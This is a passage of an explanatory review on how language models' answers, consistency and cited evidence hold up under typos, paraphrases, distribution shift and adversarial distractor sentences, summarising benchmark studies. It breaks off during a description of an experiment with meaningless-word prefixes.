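# How well language models' answers and evidence hold up when inputs change or are hostile

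## The answers, inputs and set-ups being compared

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people use such models to answer questions. The usual way to judge the answers is to give a model a fixed set of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Questions outside the test set can contain typing errors, concern subjects the test left out, or come with text written to mislead the model. Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up under such changes. Performance includes more than the number of right answers, because a model can also change its answer when the wording changes, or cite a document that does not support its answer.

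### How a model produces text, and why runs differ

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Both the question and the model's own earlier words affect each new choice.

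*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and τ is a setting, the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so software that draws at random from them will write "ball" about one time in four. Halving the temperature raises "cat" to 0.86, and doubling it lowers "cat" to 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, but its own scores give these values.) Temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token.

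Two runs of one question can give different answers because the model draws its tokens at random. Answers often differ even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove that randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". They differed because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total, and on a typical server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. With software that keeps the order fixed whatever the load, all 1,000 texts were identical, though generating them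 took longer.

Rounding matters most when no token is clearly more probable than the others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible variation for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A small difference can grow more in a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and eventually different accuracy. Experimenters also can't always choose the temperature, since some models, such as GPT-5, have no temperature setting, as Barolo notes.

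Two answers can differ in wording without disagreeing. For example, "Queens" and "New York City" can both be correct answers to the same question, because Queens is part of New York City. If an answer changes after someone adds a typo to the question, the typo may not be the cause. The experimenter first has to rerun the unaltered question to see how often the answer changes anyway.

### Written reasoning and retrieved documents

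A model's own words influence what it writes next, so having it write out intermediate steps can change its final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a solved problem with the steps written out (Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 more, 5 + 2 = 7, so the answer is 7), and the model works through a new problem in the same manner. Developers later trained models to reason this way without examples, using reinforcement learning that rewards right answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. These reasoning models write their steps before the final answer, and some let the user set how much effort goes into the steps.

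Reasoning does not supply facts missing from a model's training data, which ends at some date and does not include a company's private files. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into chunks and builds a searchable index. When a question comes in, the system may rewrite it or break it into parts, then searches the index and decides which chunks to give the model and in what form. In a fixed pipeline, a designer sets the order of these steps in advance, while in agentic retrieval the model chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and how often.

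The resulting prompt can be simple. The template in *R³AG* (2026) starts with an instruction to answer from the given documents, lists the five best matches with their titles, and ends with the question. The version without retrieval instructs the model to answer from "your own knowledge". Because retrieval adds documents to the prompt, a wrong or hostile one can appear alongside the question even when the person asking has made no mistake.

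### One question in four versions

A question from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, can stand for the rest. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used it for one of the earliest tests of its kind. Shortened and reworded, the passage runs:

> (1) In January 1880 two of Nikola Tesla's uncles paid for him to leave Gospić and study in Prague. (2) He arrived too late to enrol at the university, but he attended lectures as an auditor.

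A **clean input** is a question as it appears in the test set, such as "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", to which the answer is Prague.

A **perturbation** is an edit that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" can be misspelled as "Waht city did Telsa move to in 1880?" or reworded as "Which city became Tesla's home in 1880?"

Suppose a parasitology passage says that land snails shed the larvae of the lancet liver fluke in balls of slime, which ants eat. The question is "Which animal does the fluke enter after it leaves the snail?" and the answer is an ant. For a system tested only on biographies, this is an **out-of-distribution input**, meaning one from a population that the reference data represents poorly or not at all. The difference between that population and the one the reference data comes from is a **distribution shift**.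 Both terms depend on the reference data, so for a system built by veterinary researchers, the Tesla question would be the out-of-distribution input. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety and robustness tests, takes the training data as the reference. Outsiders find this hard to apply because the companies behind the leading closed models keep the detailed composition of their training data private. They can usually establish that an input differs from a particular test set.

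An **adversarial input** is an input that a person or a search procedure chose because it makes the system fail. If someone adds a third sentence to the passage, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880," the passage contradicts itself. Prague is still the correct answer, but a grader who uses only the passage can't tell which city is right, and it would be sensible for a model to report the conflict. **Abstention** is declining to answer or reporting that the evidence is insufficient. Whoever sets the test decides whether it counts as a failure.

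Jia and Liang avoided this difficulty by adding only sentences that didn't contradict the correct answer. Their sentence for the Tesla passage was "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which shares several words with the question but doesn't change its answer. To make such sentences, they altered the names and numbers in a question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer. A program then tried the remaining sentences on the system and kept whichever produced the worst result. Across sixteen reading systems from 2017, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75 to 36. Those systems predate today's language models, so the figures are dated, but the way the sentences were selected still matters. For one system,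 BiDAF Ensemble, choosing randomly among the approved sentences cut the score from 80.0 to 46.9, while choosing the most damaging one cut it to 34.2, so part of the drop came from searching against that particular system.

The question itself can also contain false statements, as in "Which university did Tesla attend after he moved to Chicago in 1880?" *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) tested three mid-sized models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B, and reports that false facts in users' input systematically lead models into errors. It calls these false facts "fact perturbations", although adding one changes the right response from answering the question to correcting it. The question is also not adversarial if the user simply misremembered.

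Labels vary widely between studies. *aiXamine* classifies negations that change a sentence's meaning as tests of adversarial robustness. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical answers in several languages, contrasts robustness with adversarial attacks but also lists them among its robustness tests. Classifying studies by what the experimenters did to the input is safer than relying on their labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a taxonomy of deliberate attacks that sorts them by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

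### Three ways of getting the answer

**Plain prompting** means asking in ordinary text and accepting a free-text reply, with or without written reasoning. A reply might be "Tesla moved to Prague in 1880, with money from two uncles." A program has to find the answer in this text before it can be scored. The procedure in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) converts a reply to lower case, strips stray punctuation and accepts it if it equals or contains the expected answer. If that answer is "Prague", this rule would also accept "Tesla moved to Chicago, not Prague", so a model's measured accuracy depends partly on the program that reads its replies.

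A **schema** removes the guesswork by describing, in machine-readable form, the fields an output must have and the values each may take. JSON, a common format for exchanging data, is the usual choice. A schema for the Tesla question could demand a text field for the city and a whole number for the sentence that proves it:

```json
{"city": "Prague", "evidence_sentence": 1}
```

A developer can ask for this format in the prompt or enforce it by **constrained decoding**, which blocks every token that would break the schema at each step. This controls only the form, so an output with "Chicago" in the first field would also fit the schema. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that such outputs "can still contain mistakes". The form can also fail if the model refuses the request or reaches the length limit.

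According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, turning on a schema also adds an instruction to the prompt that explains the expected format. Comparing plain prompting with a schema on this service therefore means changing both the prompt and the choice of tokens. The schema constrains the final response but not the reasoning before it. The feature does not work with Anthropic's built-in citations, so a developer who wants both a schema and evidence has to put the evidence in a field, as above.

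An **external verifier** tests an answer after the model has produced it. It may be a program, a search-based checker, a proof checker or a separate model. A web search that the model runs before answering is retrieval, not verification. For the Tesla question, a simple program could check whether the answer, "Prague", appears in the passage. A separate model could judge whether sentence 1 establishes that Tesla moved there, and a search-based checker could look up the move in a reference biography. All three should accept "Prague" on the clean passage. Once the Chicago sentence is added, the program also accepts "Chicago", and the separate model should too if the answer cites the planted sentence, so only the biography gives grounds for rejecting "Chicago".

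### Three properties that come apart

An answer is correct if it matches the right one, and accuracy is the share of questions for which that holds.

**Decision consistency** is how often a system gives the same answer to versions of an input that should get the same answer. Prague is the right answer to both the clean question and the misspelled one, but not to the fluke question, which therefore has no bearing on whether the Tesla answers are consistent. Reruns of a single question also count as versions. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* draws three responses to each question at temperature 0.7 and scores their stability separately from their correctness. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses only multiple-choice questions, where each answer is one letter, so it is easy to tell whether two answers are the same. A **flip** is a change between two versions in either the answer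 or its correctness, and the two counts can differ. For example, a system that moves from "Gospić" to "Chicago" has flipped its answer but not its correctness, because both answers are wrong.

A claim has **evidence support** if the cited source, read by itself, establishes it. The grading instructions in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) allow common knowledge and what the text clearly implies, but include the rule "Do not reward correctness from outside knowledge."

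Suppose a system answers "Prague" and cites sentence 2. The answer is correct, but sentence 2 names no city, so the citation does not support it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) distinguishes this gap from factual error. Another system answers "Gospić" to the clean, misspelled and reworded questions, so it is perfectly consistent but wrong every time. A third answers "Chicago" and cites the planted sentence. That sentence fully supports the answer even though the answer is false, because support depends on what the source states, not on whether the source is accurate.

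**Citation faithfulness** is whether the model relied on the cited source to produce the claim. Because Tesla is famous, a model may well have learned of his move to Prague from its training data. It could answer from that and attach sentence 1 afterwards, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls post-rationalization. The citation would still pass any test of whether the source supports the claim, which is what most earlier measures of citation quality score. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes citation faithfulness as a critical assumption that nobody has verified. Comparing the answer with the passage cannot show whether the model relied on it. That takes an intervention, such as changing the city in the passage and checking whether the answer changes to match.

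### The grid

Four kinds of input and three set-ups make twelve combinations, and each needs three measurements: correctness (C), decision consistency (D) and evidence support (E). The set-ups can overlap. For example, a system may fill in a schema and then pass the result to a verifier. Any of the set-ups can also include reasoning or retrieval.

| Input | Plain prompting | Schema | External verifier |
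|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: the Tesla question as it stands | C, D, E | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| Perturbed: "Waht city did Telsa…" | C, D, E | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| Out-of-distribution: the fluke question | C, D, E | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| Adversarial: the Chicago sentence added | C, D, E | C, D, E | C, D, E |

Measuring consistency means comparing a model's answer with another answer, and which one depends on the row. For a clean question, the only comparison is with answers from rerunning the same question. For perturbed and adversarial inputs, it is with the answer to the clean original. The fluke question has no clean version, so an experimenter has to write rewordings of it and compare the answers to those.

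## Rewording and typing errors: how much accuracy is lost

Comparing a model's scores on original and perturbed questions assumes that the edits didn't change the correct answers. This is a safe assumption for one misspelled city name, but researchers use programs and language models to edit thousands of test questions, and some of these edits accidentally change a question's meaning. A lower score on the edited questions can therefore mean either that the model is sensitive to small changes in wording or that some of the correct answers have changed.

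### What counts as the same question

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the difficulty of substituting synonyms. An exam question describes Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and asks which approach expresses it. The options are "Homeostatic regulation", "Goal-setting", "Expectancy-value" and "Hierarchy of needs" (the correct answer). A language model told to substitute synonyms changed them to "Equilibrium regulation", "Objective-establishing", "Anticipation-benefit" and "Ladder of necessities".

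Whether the reworded Maslow item is still the same question depends on the definition. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is removed. The item arguably passes, since the fourth option is still the best. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for clinical questions, in which each version must follow logically from the other. The item meets this test less well, because "ladder of necessities" is not the name of Maslow's theory. A student who knows the theory could probably still answer, but would also have to work out that the phrase means "hierarchy of needs". A drop in accuracy on this item is therefore better read as an effect of changing the question than as proof that the model is fragile.

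Automatic checks catch only some of these cases. A common one converts both texts to lists of numbers and measures how close they are, but Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. Asking a language model to judge is more flexible, though the result depends on what it is asked to judge. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with typos, deleted small words, or merged or split words, and 99.8 percent passed, with only five judged to have lost something crucial. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a library of text edits, had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the meaning was the same, and only 74 percent of word-level edits passed. The two studies used different edits, and Tran's standard was also stricter, since a sentence can lose some of its meaning and still have the same answer. Judges also make plain mistakes,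 as when Tran's accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

The 99.8 percent figure may also be somewhat too high. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample for Romanou and colleagues, and their labels matched the model's 94 percent of the time. Because the model rejected almost no edits, most mismatches were probably edits that an expert thought had damaged the question.

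Deleting content words, unlike misspelling them, can remove information the model needs. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) compares typos, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and redactions (deleted words) on three tasks, which are classifying the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about clinical notes. In one question about a drug's effects, redaction changed "the patient's scleral icterus and overall quality of life" to "the patient's scleral and overall quality of". Scleral icterus is yellowing of the whites of the eyes. A reader can guess "life", but "icterus" may be impossible to recover, so asking for the missing word would be a good response from a model.

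Joshi's main result is that performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 cases, where "steady" means losing less than 5 percent of the original score. Those cases count each condition three or four times, once per metric. In a breakdown that counts each condition once, 40 of 72 were steady or better. Four of the 72 lost more than half the original score, all because of redaction rather than typos or homophones. A score can also rise because an edit hides the evidence for another defensible answer. One abstract, headed "Carcinoma of the gallbladder", was labelled "digestive system disease", so a model was marked wrong for calling it a neoplasm (a tumour). The model gave the expected label once an edit had garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer".

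### Synonyms against sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at temperature 0. They used three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects; 1,000 questions from SQuAD, the Stanford collection that includes the Tesla question; and AMEGA, which has 135 open questions about clinical cases. For AMEGA, an automatic grader compares the answers with medical guidelines and awards up to 50 points a case.

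Each benchmark has two edited versions. For the synonym version, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was told to rewrite whole items while preserving the meaning and keeping technical terms. It returned the new text and a list of the words it had swapped. For the syntax version, a parser first identified the subject, object and other parts of each sentence. Fixed rules then determined which rearrangements the grammar allowed, such as changing an active sentence to a passive one, and the Llama model carried out one of them. In the Maslow example, the syntax version begins with the idea instead of with Maslow, and the answer options are unchanged.

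Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms cut average MMLU accuracy by 7.72 percentage points, while changing syntax cut it by 1.64. The difference was much smaller on SQuAD, where synonyms cut F1 by 3.38 points and syntax changes cut it by 2.72, and on AMEGA, where the drops were 1.25 and 0.54 points. They conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure.

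The MMLU figure probably reflects both the models' fragility and questions damaged by the rewording. In the Maslow example, only the synonym version changed the answer options. On SQuAD, the rewriting model was instructed to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged, and synonym changes lowered scores only slightly more than syntax changes did. The tasks and scores differ, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The results for individual models also suggest that some questions were damaged. Every model that scored above 50 percent on the clean exam lost roughly 10 to 15 percent of its score to synonyms, whatever its size. Qwen3-4B fell 9.7 points from 66.0, and Qwen3-235B, almost sixty times larger, fell 9.4 from 85.5. Damage to a fixed share of the questions would produce this pattern, but so would equal fragility across the models.

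*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked its rewordings more strictly. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases and then judged whether each asked for exactly the same information, and a second model tested whether each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 percent asked the same thing. Across 13 models and four benchmarks with free-text answers, average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 94.0 to 89.7 percent on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and from 38.3 to 37.4 percent on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The few doubtful paraphrases could explain part of these small drops, though a stricter check with several judges left the conclusions unchanged.

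### Fifteen edits on six exams

Romanou and colleagues cover a wider range of edits, in four families:

- **Word-level edits** add typos, delete small words such as "of", put spaces around punctuation, insert runs of spaces, and merge or split words.
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
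- **Paraphrasing** changes the vocabulary, the syntax or both. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and about 98 percent of the ratings from three annotators were 4 or 5 out of 5.

Romanou and colleagues applied these edits to six multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, and tested six open models along with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they say its results are a lower bound on what it can do. The table gives the loss in percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples. For each family, it shows the edit that reduced accuracy most. The last column is the plain average across all fifteen edits.

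| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level, worst | Padding, worst | Augmentation, worst | Paraphrase, worst | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
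| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

The worst edit in a family can lower accuracy far more than the others. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points, but line breaks lowered it by only 1.6 and spaces had no effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points with runs of extra spaces and 0.2 with spaces around punctuation. Picking the largest loss after seeing the results also favours edits that scored badly by chance, and a family with six edits has more chances to produce a large loss than one with three. The last column gives the average loss per edit, which ranges from 1.5 to 4.7 points. The worst-edit columns are more useful for planning for the worst formatting a model might receive.

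The typos are also more frequent than most people's. The default setting gives each word a 50 percent chance of being altered, while Joshi cites research suggesting that about 14 percent of health searches contain any typo. The average of fifteen edits doesn't predict results for real users either, because it gives five stray quotation marks the same weight as a paraphrase.

Paraphrasing the questions didn't lower any model's score much except GPT-5's, and it raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle rewording well, or that GPT-4o may have paraphrased the questions in the standard phrasing that is easiest for language models to answer. If the second explanation is right, people's own rewordings could lower scores more.

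The losses were much larger on two tasks that ask for longer answers. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level edits cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6 percent to 1.8 percent. The model often had the right logic but copied the damage into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". Programs depend on exact spelling, so the edits arguably changed the task. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1 percent to 20.5 percent. But Faghih and colleagues measured 94.2 percent for the same model on a sample of the same unaltered problems. Scores on this test evidently depend heavily on the prompts and the programs that read the answers, and these may account for some of the loss under padding.

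### Changed rankings and stacked edits

Editing a prompt can affect some models' scores more than others', which matters because people use benchmarks to choose between models. In Brittlebench, a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. For instance, with quotation marks around the prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 62.0 percent and fell behind the smaller Qwen3-4B, which averaged 68.5 percent.

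Many of the other changes in ranking were small. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings are identical, and with six models, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the usual measure (Spearman's) to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, little more than the effect of one swap, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Each model answered each version only once, so an unknown share of the swaps between models with close scores would have happened anyway if the models had retaken the clean exam.

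Kostić and colleagues found that rewording barely changed the ranking of their 23 models on MMLU, the benchmark with the largest losses. Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.98 when synonyms were swapped in and 0.99 when the syntax was changed. It was lower on SQuAD and AMEGA, between 0.87 and 0.93, and synonyms moved GPT-4.1-Nano from 8th place to 12th on SQuAD. The average loss on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether its ranking will hold.

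Real messages can contain several flaws at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with pairs of edits, and some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either edit alone. The second edit rarely undid the harm of the first. Order also mattered, because the second edit acts on text the first has already changed. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging them gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". Repeating a single edit had less regular effects. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated, but barely moved or fluctuated mildly with more spaces and line breaks.

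### How much of the variation comes from the wording

A model gets some answers right and others wrong, partly because some questions are harder and partly because some wordings suit it better. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each:

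| Question | Clean | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set of ones and zeros in which a share p are ones has variance p(1 − p). Half of the sixteen answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula divides it in two:

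Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here Y is the 1 or 0, D is the question and P is the version. The first term is the variance of the share right in each row (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) around the mean of 0.5, which is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. It represents item difficulty, because it is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second term is the average of the variances within the rows, (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125, and represents sensitivity to the prompt. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total, or 50 percent. Every column of the table has two right answers, so a brittleness score of 50 percent can occur with no loss of accuracy.

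The score was around half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so the score is an upper bound on what the wording contributes. Suppose the answers to question C were coin tosses, right half the time whatever the wording. The 0.25 in its row would be noise between runs. Only question B would show a real effect of wording, and the true prompt share would be 0.0625 out of 0.25, or 25 percent. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature 0 and assume that the noise is small, but the Thinking Machines test of Qwen3 showed that reruns can differ even at that setting. Asking each version several times would let them estimate the noise as a third term.

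The score also depends on the choice of edits, since harsher ones would raise it for every model. It doesn't count edits that change one wrong answer to another.

The prompt term accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suspect that many models have reached a similar level on these exams and so differ mainly in how well they tolerate odd formatting. Guessing may also help explain the GPQA result, because a model that is unsure between two letters may switch for almost any reason. In *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models, typos moved GPQA scores up and down without a clear trend.

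### Whether size and written reasoning help

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models handle typos and odd phrasing better than smaller ones. Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of size and the loss) but less on SQuAD and AMEGA (−0.47 and −0.67). Part of the MMLU result arises because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7 percent on the original exam, about what guessing among four options would give, and dropped 0.9 points. Among higher-scoring models, the loss was a similar proportion of the score at every size.

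In Brittlebench, Llama-3.1-70B held up better than Llama-3.1-8B on average, but the three Qwen3 models lost nearly the same amount as each other, and the middle-sized one was by far the most sensitive to quotation marks. *LANTERN* found no consistent advantage for larger models under typos either. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of a small sample of legal questions, and all three models tested got worse by differing amounts. Size may help with particular edits, but none of these studies supports choosing a larger model to reduce sensitivity.

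Written reasoning gives a model the chance to restate a garbled question before answering. Romanou and colleagues tested whether this helps, using Claude Opus 4.5 and the three most damaging word-level edits. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought prompting (from 92.00 to 89.21 percent) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02 to 90.64 percent). The 0.41-point difference between these drops is statistically significant but small, and Claude was still less accurate on edited questions with reasoning than on clean questions without it. A GPT-5 judge also rated the reasoning lower in quality when the questions were edited, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

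These drops are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost with the same three edits in the main experiment. This analysis pools all the questions, so large exams count for more, and it leaves out questions where a program could not find the answer in the reply. If leaving out those replies explains part of the gap, some of the drop in the main experiment came from formatting problems rather than lost knowledge.

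Being able to write out an answer made a bigger difference in *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 900 questions with one polite, insulting or random word (such as "banana") added to the end. When the models had to answer in one token, random words lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 59.1 percent to 45.9 and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7 to 60.3. When they could answer freely, the same kind of edit lowered Gemini's accuracy from 79.4 to 77.7 and GPT-5-nano's from 76.2 to 74.6, and most of the losses across all seven models were no longer statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, falling from 38.2 to 34.3. A one-token limit leaves no space to write out arithmetic, so this comparison starts from a much harsher condition than Claude's.

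Neither experiment tested a reasoning model at full effort. Romanou and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting only on Claude. GPT-5 can reason at length but ran at its minimal reasoning setting.

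## Answers that change while average accuracy stays the same

Average accuracy typically moved only a little when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased questions. The share of answers that change can be much larger, because an edit that makes some right answers wrong can also make some wrong answers right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then answers edited versions that have the same correct answers:

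| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 80 percent both times, but 80 questions, or 8 percent, went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This can't be worked out from the totals, because with 800 right answers each time, anywhere from 0 to 400 questions could have changed. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of this kind to prove that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee stable answers to individual questions.

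### Same answer, same correctness, same result on a rerun

The 8 percent includes only answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model also switched to a different wrong answer on 30 of the 160 questions it missed both times, 110 answers changed in total. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses "flips" only for changes in correctness. It leaves out wrong-to-wrong changes partly because two free-text answers rarely match word for word. On multiple-choice tests, including them would have raised the count by 19 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, and by 43 percent on MMLU.

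Some answers change even when the prompt is not edited. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models the same reasoning questions in their original form, with new option labels, with the options reordered, and in the original form again. On 50 questions with objective answers, GPT-4o got 39 right with both the original and the new labels, but eleven of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so the new labels may not explain all eleven changes.

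Satla and Nagaraj chose GPT-4o as an illustration after seeing the results, and other models behaved differently. In a group of ten model versions run at temperature 0, reordering the options changed about 17 more answers per hundred than a rerun did. In a group of thirteen run without a temperature setting, the difference was less than one per hundred. The groups contain different models, so the gap can't be attributed to temperature, but it shows that some models' answers barely change after such edits.

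Much of the apparent effect of wording can come from variation between runs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a logic task about which things are in front of or behind others, GPT-5 gave the same answer 85.7 percent of the time when given an equivalent prompt and 93.7 percent of the time when given an identical one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 57.3 and 64.8 percent, so most of its disagreement would have appeared without any rewording. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, 113 of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature 0.

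In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy varied by only 0.2 points across five runs of the whole test. This is good evidence that the score is repeatable, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

An edit that leaves average accuracy about the same corrects about as many answers as it spoils. This may seem odd, because a good model has fewer wrong answers than right ones to change, and on a four-option exam a random change from a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of landing on the right one. In the example above, 5 percent of the right answers became wrong, so 20 percent of the wrong answers had to become right to keep accuracy the same.

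Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. They studied compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory. On MMLU, the gap for Llama-2-70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances swap two options more easily when their probabilities are close. In one 4-bit version of the model, 5.0 percent of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. The wrong answers that changed became right somewhat more often than chance would predict.

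In published results, newly correct answers often nearly offset newly wrong ones. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong was 12 percent. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were exactly equal, and in half of those, answers to at least 7.2 percent of questions switched.

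### Meaningless words before the question

Compression changes the model, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for the same cancellation when only the input changes. They made up words from three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", and removed any that resembled common English words. They used these words to make ten irrelevant texts of about 10,000 tokens each. The model received one of these texts as a separate message before the question.

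Zhang and colleagues took 190 questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA. They tested eight models at temperature 1, with reasoning turned off or set to the lowest effort available. Each model answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with a string in front of it, twice for each of the ten strings.

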